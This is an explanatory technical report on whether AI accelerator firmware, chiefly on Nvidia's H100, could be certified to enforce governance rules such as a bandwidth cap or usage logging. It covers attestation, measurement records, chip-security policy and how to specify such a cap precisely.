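# Checking that AI accelerator firmware enforces a certified governance rule

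## What does it mean to certify that firmware enforces a rule?

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best-known examples. An accelerator also has several small processors that manage things like power, memory, security and the links to other chips. Firmware is the low-level code that runs on those processors. The vendor writes it, normally keeps the source code private, and ships only the binary, the machine code that the device executes.

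Firmware can in principle enforce a rule about how a chip is used. It could stop the chip from exchanging data with its neighbours above a certain speed, or keep a record of every job. Such a rule is called a governance property. A government may want to know whether firmware enforces the rule, but it cannot read the code, and the company that can read it has an interest in the answer. Certification is one way to address this. A certifier examines the firmware and issues a signed statement that firmware with a particular fingerprint enforces the rule. The chip reports the fingerprint of the firmware it runs, and anyone who trusts the certifier can check that it matches the one in the statement.

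As of December 2026, there seems to be no public example of such a certificate for an AI accelerator, although most of the components exist. Much of the evidence on whether it could work therefore comes from security firmware, the limits that vendors once put on graphics chips, and other kinds of regulated devices.

### Hashes, signatures and attestation

The fingerprint is a hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if any bit of the file changes. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. A valid signature on a firmware file is good evidence of who released it and that nobody has altered it since. With secure boot, the chip checks the vendor's signature on each piece of firmware at startup and refuses to run any piece that fails. These checks don't establish what the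 code does, so a vendor can still sign firmware that has a serious bug or no bandwidth cap, and the chip will run it.

Secure boot stops unauthorized firmware from running on the chip, but it doesn't give a remote party evidence of what firmware the chip is running. Measurement and attestation provide that evidence. A measurement is a hash of firmware or configuration that the device records when it starts. An attestation is a signed report of those measurements. The verifier is the party that checks this report against reference values, which are the measurements it expects.

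Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), an explainer from an industry standards body, describes the usual attestation sequence. The device holds a unique key pair, and the vendor issues a certificate for that key before shipping. The device signs claims about its own state and sends them, with the certificate, to the verifier. The verifier compares the claims with a policy, passes or fails the device, and must then grant or withhold something based on the result, since an attestation has no effect on security if it only goes into a log that nobody reads.

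According to the same explainer, a software hash is meaningful only once someone ties it to something real, such as an audit. For example, a state could compel a cloud provider to deploy compromised software. The hash of the compromised build would match the provider's own list, and the customer would see a pass. Trusted Computing Group suggests two remedies. A vendor can undergo a single vetted audit that all customers rely on, which spreads the cost. Or the operator can publish its binaries for anyone to inspect, backed by a transparency log, a public record that nobody can change without detection, although the log does not guarantee that anyone has inspected the binaries.

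### Attaching a property to a hash

Certifying a governance property is a more specific version of the audit idea. Suppose a chip reports a measurement that begins 7f3a. In ordinary attestation, the verifier looks this up in the vendor's list and finds that it matches a particular version of the vendor's firmware. The verifier can then tell whether somebody has swapped the firmware, but not whether the chip limits its bandwidth, unless the verifier already knows how that version behaves.

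A certifier adds a second signed document, stating that firmware with the measurement 7f3a enforces the bandwidth cap. The verifier checks the chip's signature on the measurement and the certifier's signature on the statement to learn that the firmware enforces the cap, without having to see or judge the code. Researchers in trusted computing call the general idea property-based attestation.

Certification is attractive because the vendor needs to show its source code to at most one certifier, rather than to every customer and government, and because one analysis covers every chip that runs the same firmware. The drawback is that the verifier must then trust the certifier, who may be careless, under pressure, or working for the other side.

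Any change to the file changes the hash, so even a one-line bug fix produces firmware that the old certificate does not cover, and the certifier has to certify the new version. If a chip reports an uncertified hash, the verifier does not know whether it follows the rule and has to decide how to treat it. That decision can be expensive. Trusted Computing Group points out that one bad attestation signal can cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly condemned, and that the largest AI machines have almost no slack and need nearly every component working.

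### Two rules, and who might want them

Two examples run through everything that follows.

The property "bandwidth cap enforced" means that an accelerator cannot exchange data with other accelerators faster than a set rate. Developers train large models by spreading the work over thousands of chips, which must constantly pass results to one another. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats high-bandwidth links between accelerators as a key requirement for state-of-the-art training, and therefore as a natural place to apply a rule. The report suggests encrypting the connections between chips, which could let outsiders verify how a cluster is connected and, where regulations authorise it, limit how many accelerators can join. A speed cap is cruder but has a similar aim, since a chip with slow links stays useful for smaller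 jobs but becomes much less useful in a giant cluster.

An export-control agency is the obvious user of such a certificate. If it could rely on the cap, it might allow exports of capped chips to buyers who are barred from getting uncapped ones. O'Gara and colleagues argue more broadly that monitoring hardware could reduce the need for wide export controls, but that governments might need extremely high confidence before rolling any back. Vendors also have a commercial reason to want a reliable cap, because some customers have bought large numbers of gaming GPUs and wired them together for AI training, against Nvidia's terms of service.

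The property "usage logging active" means that the accelerator records the work it does, such as how many operations it performed and when, and that its operator cannot switch the record off or edit it. A domestic regulator is the likely user of this certification. The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on numbers with a decimal point). In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until a later order revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, found that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. None has an independent technical means of checking those figures, which a log kept by the chip would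 provide.

Export officials might want logs too. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, describes new US Commerce Department rules on remote access to GPU servers, with Malaysia and Singapore among the countries concerned. A chip can be where its licence permits while somebody else uses it from abroad. A location check would miss that, and a usage record might help catch it, but only if it included enough about who ran the job.

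Parties to an international agreement could want either property, or both. States that suspect each other of breaking a limit on AI development have a reason to break it first, and O'Gara and colleagues see verifiable assurance as a way to remove that reason. An international agreement is the hardest setting for a certificate because the party running the chips may be a government able to attack them, and neither side has much reason to believe the other's experts.

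Existing chips already have some of the hardware that both rules need. Ansari, drawing on earlier work at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, reports that Nvidia's H100 has counters for floating-point operations and for traffic over NVLink (Nvidia's direct link between GPUs) and PCIe (the general-purpose connection to the host computer). Chip designers could adapt these counters for governance by adding logic that sets a maximum value. But the counters were designed for debugging, and firmware interfaces can reach them, so Ansari judges this the weakest of three possible designs against an adversary. Ansari rates on-chip metering as a whole "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The survey cites one estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop it, and that it would take 4 more years for enough of the new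 chips to be in use. Ansari based the ratings on published literature, taking the more cautious view where sources disagreed, and did not test any chips, so the ratings are best read as a summary of expert opinion in early 2026.

### The chain of claims behind a certificate

A certificate that maps a hash to "bandwidth cap enforced" combines five claims, all of which have to be true.

1. The specification captures the rule. A specification is a statement of the property precise enough for someone to show it true or false of a device. If the rule is that chips must not exchange data quickly, and the specification limits only NVLink, then a chip could meet the specification while sending data at full speed over PCIe.
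2. The analysed code meets the specification. This is what most people have in mind when they think of certification. The certifier tests the firmware, takes the binary apart, reads the source or proves a theorem about it, and concludes that the cap holds.
3. The analysed code is the code behind the hash. A certifier who reviewed source code still needs a reason to believe that the vendor compiled that source, and nothing else, into the binary with hash 7f3a.
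4. The hash covers everything that matters. A chip's behaviour also depends on things outside any one firmware image, such as stored settings, fuses (tiny links that the factory burns to fix an option permanently) and the code on the other small processors. If one of these can turn the cap off, two chips can report the same hash while only one of them enforces the rule.
5. The chip keeps behaving that way in use. The chip takes a measurement when the firmware starts. An attacker who exploits a bug an hour later can change what the firmware does without changing the recorded hash, and an attacker with a soldering iron may not need the firmware at all.

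Establishing one claim does not make up for a failure in another. A correct proof about the source code is of little use to the verifier if the vendor shipped a different build. The claims also require different kinds of evidence from different people. Lawyers and engineers have to agree on the specification, software analysts have to examine the code, and a hardware expert has to identify what the measurement leaves out.

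Strong evidence about the code alone can still leave a certificate weak, because the certificate depends on all five claims. Suppose a verifier is 95 percent confident of each claim, assuming that the earlier ones hold. The verifier's confidence that all five hold is then 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77 percent. To be 95 percent confident of all five, the verifier needs about 99 percent confidence in each. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured such confidence levels for accelerator firmware.

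Attestation alone establishes none of the five. It shows only that a signed measurement from a device with a genuine key matches a reference value. Even that assumes that the key has not leaked and that the part of the chip that takes the measurement works correctly. Attestation does not show whether the matching firmware caps bandwidth, logs usage or does neither.

### Where matters stand in late 2026

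No law in force appears to require anyone to certify that an accelerator's firmware enforces a governance property. The closest thing in the United States is a bill, the Chip Security Act, which concerns where chips are, not how fast they communicate or what they record. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025 to fight the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would require the Secretary of Commerce, within a year of enactment, to mandate a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad that allows reliable verification of whether a chip has been illegally diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable".

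The bill allows firmware mechanisms but does not require them. Its definition covers "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism", and periodic on-site audits count. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the choices as facility inspections, company attestations (a firm's own declarations, not signed reports from a chip) and location signals that a GPU sends when it comes online. The Commerce Department could therefore satisfy the act without relying on firmware. If it chose location signals, the same chain of claims would apply, with "answers location checks honestly" in place of "bandwidth cap enforced".

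In mid-November, negotiators were considering the Chip Security Act and two other chip-security measures for the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a slate of bills to restrict advanced chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The article does not name the Chip Security Act among them.

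People disagree about whether vendors could comply. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." According to Newsroom America's report on the interview, Foster said that they never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Even if Foster's account is right, it concerns only whether Nvidia can build such a mechanism, not whether it can convince a sceptical outsider that the mechanism works.

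Foster also plans a stricter bill for the new year that would require operators to have licences for advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* described an earlier plan for rules to stop unlicensed chips from booting. A rule like that would come much closer to certified firmware behaviour than location tracking does, because the chip itself would have to block booting without a licence, and somebody would have to verify that it does.

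Nvidia introduced an optional monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. A software agent on the host computer sends data about each GPU to Nvidia's cloud service. According to Nvidia's announcement, operators can track power use, utilisation, memory bandwidth and interconnect health, confirm that software settings are consistent, and spot errors. According to Slashdot's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech*, a summary of a Reuters report, the software can also estimate which country a chip is in from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers.

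On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips in audits by the US export-control agency. The tool then covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a modest share of the world's stock, since O'Gara and colleagues gave more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a single frontier developer uses for training.

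Of the products on the market, Fleet Intelligence is the closest to "usage logging active". Customers install its agent on machines they control, so the completeness of the record depends partly on their cooperation. The service also doesn't enforce anything. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reports that Nvidia describes it as strictly observational, and Nvidia could not use it to switch off a smuggled chip. The agent is open source, so outsiders can inspect it, but this doesn't let them inspect the GPU's firmware.

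The service includes an integrity check, which Nvidia's technical introduction describes as using Nvidia's remote attestation service and its Reference Integrity Manifests, files in which Nvidia publishes reference values. Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence* notes that the check covers only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, while older Hopper chips, such as the H100, get monitoring without it. Nvidia makes the chip, writes the firmware, publishes the reference values and operates the service that checks the GPU against them. A pass is good evidence that a GPU runs firmware Nvidia recognises, but it provides no independent evidence of what that firmware does.

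## What does a firmware hash cover on a real accelerator?

The example certificate was written for a chip that reports a single hash, 7f3a. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU from the Hopper generation, returns a signed report with 64 separate records. Before attaching "bandwidth cap enforced" to such a report, a certifier has to know which records matter, what each one is a hash of, and what can change on the chip without changing any of them.

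Nvidia built this reporting for confidential computing, a mode that hides a cloud customer's code and data from the company operating the server. The customer works inside an encrypted virtual machine (a software-defined computer that can share a physical server with others) and wants proof that the attached GPU is genuine and correctly set up before sending it anything. The design therefore protects the customer and treats the server's operator as the possible attacker. Under a governance rule, the customer may want to cheat, and the customer controls the virtual machine and the GPU driver inside it (the program the operating system uses to control the GPU). A protection that works well for confidential computing may therefore do little to enforce a bandwidth cap.

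### How the chip starts

The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* (2026) sets out the startup sequence for Hopper and its successor, Blackwell.

1. When the GPU gets power, a small processor called the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts from read-only memory inside the chip. Nobody can change that code after manufacture.
2. The driver waits until the FSP is ready, then sends it a message. The message contains the memory address of the next program, the first mutable code (FMC), along with that program's hash, a public key and a signature.
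3. The FSP checks the signature and, if it is valid, starts the FMC.
4. The FMC checks and loads the GSP resource manager (GSP-RM), a large closed program that runs on another small processor, the GPU System Processor (GSP).

GSP-RM is the program that matters most for a governance property. According to RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025), a report of a talk by an Nvidia vice president, the host's driver used to configure the GPU by writing directly to its control registers, which are small storage cells in the hardware. On newer chips, the driver sends higher-level commands to the GSP, which translates them into register writes. The GSP has full access to everything in the GPU. Even if the logic for a bandwidth cap were elsewhere on the chip, a certifier would have to rule out that GSP-RM could undo it, so GSP-RM belongs to the trusted computing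 base of almost any rule.

NVIDIA's GSP firmware is a large program, which makes it hard to rule out any particular behavior. *NVIDIA GSP Firmware*, a blog post from mid-2021, listed the image at 34 MB, in a single file with code for the older Turing and Ampere generations. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* gives a later total of 62 MB for several files. Neither figure is for a Hopper or Blackwell image alone, and file size overstates the amount of code for one chip, since a file also holds data and support for other chips. But if only a tenth of the 34 MB were instructions for one chip, at four bytes each, there would still be about 850,000 instructions.

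The chip has other processors too. RISC-V International says Nvidia chips typically have 10 to 40 small processor cores, which run a selection from more than 30 control and management applications. That range covers Nvidia's products in general, so the number for an H100 could be anywhere in it. Many of these cores probably don't affect link speed or logging, but a certifier would need Nvidia's internal documents to tell which ones.

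The firmware also changes often. According to the *GSP Firmware* chapter of Nvidia's driver manual, the GSP image comes as a file with the driver and has the same version number. Phoronix notes that the interface between the two is not stable, so new driver versions bring revised firmware. A certifier of GSP-RM would have to keep up with Nvidia's driver releases, or operators would have to stay on old drivers and go without the security fixes in newer ones.

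The same manual describes a driver option that disables GSP firmware. It doesn't specify whether a Hopper or Blackwell GPU can run without that firmware. If one can, disabling the firmware would also remove any cap that exists only in GSP-RM, and the verifier would have to detect that the GSP-RM record was missing or different.

### What researchers could see from outside

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2026) is the most detailed public account of these processors. The team, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, studied an H100 in confidential mode without access to the firmware's source. Nvidia publishes the source of its kernel-mode driver, which communicates with the GSP, so the team added code to the driver to record that traffic. For closed software, such as the runtime library that programs use to access the GPU, they loaded modified libraries and observed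 the calls the software made. They then checked their inferences against Nvidia's patents. The patents are more detailed than Nvidia's white papers, but lawyers wrote them to cover as many designs as possible.

The host reaches the H100's registers through a 16 MB window of addresses. To measure how much the host can see, one team read the whole window four bytes at a time (about 4.2 million reads), once in normal mode and once in confidential mode. In normal mode, 7.94 percent of the reads (about 333,000) returned a non-zero value. In confidential mode, only 1,042 did, and 99.78 percent returned zero, because a hardware filter hides most registers from the host.

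The scan is good evidence that the filter works, but a certifier can't use it to map what the filter hides, because a zero can mean either a hidden register or an address with nothing behind it. Nvidia also doesn't publish what each of the 1,042 readable fields does or why the host needs it, though Gu and colleagues ask it to. One of these fields could be relevant to link speed. The team only read the fields, so the scan doesn't show which of them a host could also write.

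Outside confidential mode there is no such filter, and host administrators can freely read and change control registers. A cap that depended on a register value would be hard to defend there, so a certificate for it would probably have to require confidential mode or a comparable lock that Nvidia would have to add.

The team also intercepted the commands that the driver sends to GSP-RM and decoded 1,588 command types, using definitions from Nvidia's software development kit. They found that the chip and the driver encrypt the content of each command but leave most of the surrounding data unencrypted in shared memory, including the positions of the next command to read and write. An attacker on the host could alter those positions to reorder, repeat or drop commands. If a cap took effect only when the driver sent a "limit the links" command at startup, dropping that command might be enough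 to avoid the cap.

For a governance rule, the number of commands (1,588) may matter more than the leak. Encryption protects the commands from the host, but an operator who controls the driver can legitimately send any of them. Certifying the cap would require showing that no command or sequence of commands lifts it. Gu and colleagues did not attempt this because they were studying whether a customer's data stays secret.

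The researchers could not see much of what happens inside the chip, including how the GSP hands over to SEC2, a third security processor. They also could not determine which processor produces the attestation report. An Nvidia talk attributed the job to the FSP, while the patents attribute it to SEC2. The researchers reasonably consider the question unimportant for confidential computing, because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. But a certifier who wanted to examine the code that takes the measurements would need to know which processor runs it. The study also covers little of NVLink, because the team's system did not support confidential computing across several GPUs and they tested one GPU at a time.

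### How a verifier checks the report

A verifier that wants to check an H100 goes through roughly these steps.

1. It sends the GPU a nonce, a random number for this one request, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
2. It checks a chain of five certificates, from the key that signs the report up to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, in case someone has tampered with the driver's copy, and asks an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any of them.
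3. It checks the signature on the report.
4. It reads two version numbers from the report, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS (startup firmware stored on the card itself). It downloads the matching reference file for each from Nvidia and checks that Nvidia signed them.
5. It compares the records in the report with the values that the two files allow. If one doesn't match, the GPU fails.

The GPU derives the signing key from a secret in its fuses and some of the firmware measurements, which makes it hard for altered early firmware to pass as the original.

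The 7f3a in the earlier example is therefore a set of hashes from two sources, and a certificate has to cover both. It could name a driver version and a VBIOS version and rely on Nvidia's reference files, or it could list the acceptable hashes itself. Listing them is safer because Nvidia can apparently approve more than one value for the same record. The verifier looks for a match with the "allowed values", and Nvidia's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* shows a file format with a count of alternatives for every entry. A certifier who relied on the file alone would be vouching for every value in it, including values that Nvidia might add later for reasons unrelated to the rule.

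Nvidia has had a legitimate reason to accept new measurement values, because it repairs faulty memory on some Hopper GPUs by programming fuses that permanently turn off the bad channel. The repair changed the measurements, and GPUs with certain older drivers then failed attestation although nobody had attacked them. Nvidia advises customers to move to a newer driver, which recognises repaired GPUs. The incident is evidence that the report reflects at least some fuses. It also shows that two healthy chips with identical firmware can report different hashes.

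### What the records mean

A certifier has to know what a record measures before relying on it. Nvidia doesn't appear to have published this for the GPU. The entries in the RIM guide's example have names like "Measurement_0" and "Measurement_1", and the guide explains the file's structure but not what the chip hashed to get each value.

The gap causes trouble in ordinary use. In early 2026 a Google Cloud customer reported that an H100 kept failing attestation after restarts of the virtual machine (lripoll96, 2026, *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot*). Every signature and version check passed, and only record 9, labelled "Firmware", was wrong. It had the same wrong value both times, which suggests a systematic cause and not random corruption. The customer asked Nvidia what record 9 corresponds to. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists the mismatch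 as a known issue, says Google and Nvidia are working on a fix, and recommends fully stopping and restarting the machine. That advice is reasonable for a cloud customer, but an inspector checking a bandwidth cap would want to know whether record 9 had anything to do with the links, and couldn't find out from public documents.

Nvidia's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* has a table that describes every record for the ConnectX-8 network card. Record 11 is a hash of the network firmware, records 3 to 6 are hashes of firmware configuration, and record 12 is a hash of hardware configuration. The table also shows which records the reference file leaves out, such as record 13, which covers hardware configuration specific to one card. Nvidia has not published a similar table for its GPUs, but no technical limit prevents it from doing so.

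The word "driver" in Nvidia's reference files can mislead. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that the GPU still passed the check against the driver reference file after they loaded a modified kernel driver. Someone replied that the GPU's measurements cover the VBIOS, fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, but not the driver itself, which runs on the host's CPU. Assurance about the driver has to come from the CPU's own attestation. The thread is informal, and the person replying may not speak for Nvidia, but the user's experiment supports the answer.

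Nvidia's verification software then condenses the result into a list of claims. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the hardware model, the firmware versions, whether the measurements matched, whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is on. An optional claim identifies the connections between a GPU and its NVSwitches, the chips that route NVLink traffic among GPUs. This could help an inspector work out how a cluster is wired. No claim gives a link speed, an NVLink setting or anything about usage.

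### Settings outside the firmware image

Nvidia's Product Reconfiguration Control (PRC) can query and modify a GPU's configuration without updating its firmware, according to the Linux kernel documentation. Each setting, or "knob", has an identifying number, an active value that applies now, and a persistent value that is kept in a small store called the InfoROM and takes effect at later startups. The documentation's examples of knobs are confidential computing mode, memory error correction, a mode for sharing one GPU among several virtual machines, and NVLink configuration.

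For a bandwidth cap, the main concern is NVLink configuration. Suppose Nvidia implements the cap in GSP-RM but has the firmware read the limit from a configuration setting, so that the same firmware can serve both capped and uncapped products. Vendors like this arrangement because they maintain only one image. Two GPUs could then report the same firmware hash even though only one enforces the cap.

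**The public record does not show whether the NVLink settings appear in the GPU's attestation report.** The Linux documentation does not specify whether the chip measures any of the knobs. It also does not specify who has permission to change the NVLink knob or what that knob controls, which might be speed, the number of active links or something else.

The report might also cover settings. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the IBM and Ohio State study, describes the report as including "current security settings" as well as firmware measurements. Nvidia's ConnectX-8 card reports hashes of its configuration, so the company clearly knows how to measure settings and sees value in doing so.

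Measuring every register on a GPU is impractical, so Nvidia measures a selection, enough to show that the chip has entered confidential mode properly. Similarly, for network cards, Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains that the reference file includes only measurements that affect the device's security. Link speed isn't obviously a security setting, since a GPU with unusually fast or slow links keeps a customer's data just as secret. An engineer choosing what to measure for confidential computing would therefore have little reason to include the link settings. This is my guess, but an outsider can't infer from the design's purpose which settings Nvidia measures.

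Someone with an H100 and permission to change its settings could test whether its attestation report covers the NVLink setting. They would take a report, change the setting, restart the GPU, take a second report and compare the 64 records. If no record changed, the report doesn't cover the setting, and a certificate that depends on it can't be relied on without further protection. If a record did change, the tester would also learn something about what that record means. No one seems to have published the result of such a test.

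Nvidia could also design the cap so that no setting affects it. The cap could be a constant in the firmware, which the hash would cover, or a fuse that the factory burns and the chip measures. Either option would mean a separate product or a separate firmware image for capped chips.

### The rest of the server

A rule about communication must also cover devices outside the GPU. In an eight-GPU Hopper server, NVLink traffic passes through NVSwitches, which have their own firmware. A GPU can also send data over PCIe to a network card, and from there to any other machine. Nvidia's service for distributing reference files has separate entries for NVSwitches and network cards, according to the page *nvidia endorsement distribution api* from the IETF, an internet standards body.

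Other boards in the system have external roots of trust, small security chips that each check and measure one component. Nvidia's *eRoT Measurements* covers switch trays, where these components include the NVSwitches and the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer for managing the server remotely. Each root of trust returns 64 records, and Nvidia publishes what these ones are. They include the firmware the component started with, the fuses that block old firmware versions, and whether anyone has installed a debug token. Nvidia warns verifiers that the numbering can change with firmware updates, so a certificate that identified a measurement only as "record 62" could later refer to the wrong one.

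The BMC can reach the GPU without going through the operating system, and in the threat model that Gu and colleagues describe, an attacker can use it to change GPU configuration. Confidential mode restricts this access. According to the Nvidia white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the GPU then blocks every path to customer data and leaves only basic health information on the other paths. The white paper doesn't address whether the BMC can still change an NVLink setting.

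According to the white paper, Nvidia disables the GPU's performance counters in full confidential mode because an attacker could use them to infer what a customer is running. Ansari's survey identified the H100's counters for arithmetic and link traffic as possible building blocks for governance. If these are among the disabled counters, they can't be used to log usage in the mode with the strongest protection against tampering. A development mode keeps the counters available for tuning software, but a verifier checking for confidential computing would normally reject it. A logging feature would probably need counters that only the firmware can read, so that the firmware could publish totals without exposing the fine detail an attacker could use.

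### What each certificate would have to pin down

The tables below apply this to the two running examples. "Pin down" means the certificate states what the part must be and the verifier can check it. The requirements are inferences from how the hardware works, since Nvidia has built neither feature in this form.

**Bandwidth cap enforced**

| Part | Does the certificate have to pin it down? | Can a verifier check it from public documents? |
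|---|---|---|
| Firmware image | Yes. GSP-RM can reach the whole GPU, so a different version could lift the cap. The VBIOS and FMC matter too. | Partly. The GPU's report covers firmware, but Nvidia hasn't published which record covers which program. |
| Settings | Yes, unless the firmware ignores them. NVLink configuration and confidential mode are the main ones. | Not for NVLink. Nothing public shows whether the report includes it. |
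| Fuses | Yes, if any fuse affects the links or unlocks debugging. | Partly. The report reflects some fuses, but there is no public list. |
| Board firmware | Yes for the NVSwitches if they help enforce the cap, and for the BMC if it can change link settings. | Largely. On switch trays, external roots of trust report both, and Nvidia publishes what their records mean. |
| Network card | Yes, if the cap covers traffic between servers and the GPU doesn't limit its own PCIe traffic. | Yes for the ConnectX-8. Other cards need their own documentation. |
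| Host driver | Only if the cap depends on the driver sending the right commands. A good design would avoid this. | Not from the GPU's report. The CPU's attestation has to cover it. |

**Usage logging active**

| Part | Does the certificate have to pin it down? | Can a verifier check it from public documents? |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware image | Yes. It has to count the work, record the time and protect the log. | Partly, as for the bandwidth cap. |
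| Settings | Yes. A setting could switch off the log or the counters behind it, and confidential mode already disables performance counters. | Partly. The verifier reports debug status, but no public claim covers counters or logging. |
| Fuses | Yes for those that hold the device's secret key or control debugging, since either could let someone forge a log. | Partly. A valid signature is evidence of a genuine key, but there is no public list of measured fuses. |
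| Board firmware | Only if it supplies the time or stores the log. If the GPU signs and numbers each entry, other parts can delete entries but can't hide the gap. | Largely, for components with an external root of trust. |
| Network card | Usually not. It could block delivery of a signed log but couldn't alter it unnoticed. | Yes for the ConnectX-8, if needed. |
| Host driver | Yes, if the log has to record who ran a job, because the GPU can't observe that for itself. | Not from the GPU's report. The CPU's attestation has to cover it. |

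## How is a phrase such as “bandwidth cap enforced” made precise enough to check?

A certifier who knows exactly which firmware images, settings and fuses a certificate has to cover still can't start the analysis, because "bandwidth cap enforced" doesn't describe any particular behaviour. The phrase doesn't specify the maximum speed, the links it applies to, or whether a chip may briefly exceed the limit if it slows down afterwards, so two honest experts could agree about everything the firmware does and still disagree about whether it complies.

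### From register writes to bytes

A firmware binary consists of instructions such as "load this number", "compare these two" and "store the result at this address". Suppose an analyst finds an instruction that writes the number 8 to a control register. To conclude that the chip can't exchange more than 400 gigabytes per second (GB/s), the analyst also has to know that the register sets the number of active NVLink connections, that each connection carries at most 50 GB/s, that the hardware obeys the register, and that no other code writes a different number later. Only the last of these is about the firmware, and the first three are about the hardware and can't be established from the binary.

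This distance between what a binary shows and what a rule is about is called the semantic gap. Hardware documentation closes part of it by explaining what each register does, and a specification closes another part by turning the rule into a statement about measurable quantities.

The specification has to come before the analysis. Without one, an analyst can only describe what the code does, and may treat whatever limit the code contains as the rule. The vendor would also have a reason to argue for an interpretation of the rule that its firmware already satisfies.

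### Defining the bandwidth cap

A workable definition of the cap has three numbers and a list:

> In every window of length W, the bytes sent over the listed links total at most R × W + b.

R is the permitted rate, W is the length of the counting window, and b is an allowance for short bursts. For example, Nvidia's technical overview of the Hopper design lists 18 NVLink connections on the H100, each carrying 25 GB/s in each direction, for a total of 18 × 25 × 2 = 900 GB/s. Suppose the cap is 400 GB/s for both directions combined.

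If W is one second and b is zero, the chip may move 400 GB in any one second. At full speed that takes about 444 milliseconds, and the links must stay idle for the other 556. Training tends to alternate between computing and exchanging results. If each training step lasts a second and needs the links for less than 444 milliseconds, the cap doesn't slow it. If W is one millisecond, the chip may move only 0.4 GB in any one millisecond, so an exchange that takes 444 milliseconds at full speed takes a full second.

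Real training traffic comes in bursts. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, built a prototype that monitors traffic between two servers, each with two A100 GPUs. The link between the servers could carry 12.5 GB/s each way. The monitor took a reading every 15 seconds and they averaged the readings over five minutes, so their graphs showed training traffic as a flat line at 2 to 3 GB/s. They explain that the true signal would be a series of spikes near the link's full speed. A cap of 5 GB/s on the five-minute average would therefore not have slowed this training, but the same cap on a one-millisecond average would have.

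The word "every" in the definition also matters. Suppose the firmware counts bytes in separate clock seconds and resets its counter at each tick. A chip could then run at full speed for the last 444 milliseconds of one second and the first 444 of the next, moving 800 GB in less than a second without the counter exceeding the cap. The definition forbids this because it applies to every one-second window, including those that contain the whole burst.

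If the inequality applies only to windows of one fixed length W, the burst allowance b raises the long-run limit from R to R + b/W. With W at one second and b at 40 GB, the chip may send 440 GB every second indefinitely. To avoid this, the specification can require the inequality to hold for windows of every length, so that the extra 40 GB makes almost no difference over an hour. Network engineers enforce this version with a "token bucket", a counter that gains R tokens per second up to a maximum of b and loses one for each byte sent. The sender has to wait whenever the bucket is empty.

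A token bucket's burst allowance b must be above zero, because a link sends each packet at full speed and a short enough window around a single packet would exceed the cap. A cap that works by switching links off doesn't need this allowance. With 8 of its 18 links active, an H100 can't exceed 400 GB/s over any window.

"Sent" is also ambiguous. If it covers only outgoing data, the chip may send 400 GB/s and receive another 400 GB/s, or 800 GB/s in total. The H100 can send at most 450 GB/s, so on that reading the cap reduces its maximum sending speed by only about a ninth.

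Even "bytes" needs a definition, because Nvidia reports link speed in two ways. Its figure of 25 GB/s per link is the "effective" rate, but *H100 NVL status show 18/17 links?*, a thread on Nvidia's forum, includes a user's output from Nvidia's status tool that lists each active link at 26.562 GB/s. The difference of about 6 percent is probably overhead, such as error-detection data. An inspector who relied on the tool would calculate 425 GB/s for a chip with eight active links and could wrongly report a violation.

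A careless specification could fail worst in its list of the links that the cap covers. On an H100, a list that includes only NVLink leaves out PCIe, which can carry another 128 GB/s, counting both directions. Adding PCIe means that ordinary work, such as loading training data, also counts toward the cap. The GPU can't detect whether data it sends to the host computer will end up on a disk or in another GPU, so the specification has to either count all PCIe traffic or leave it uncounted and have another part of the server limit it.

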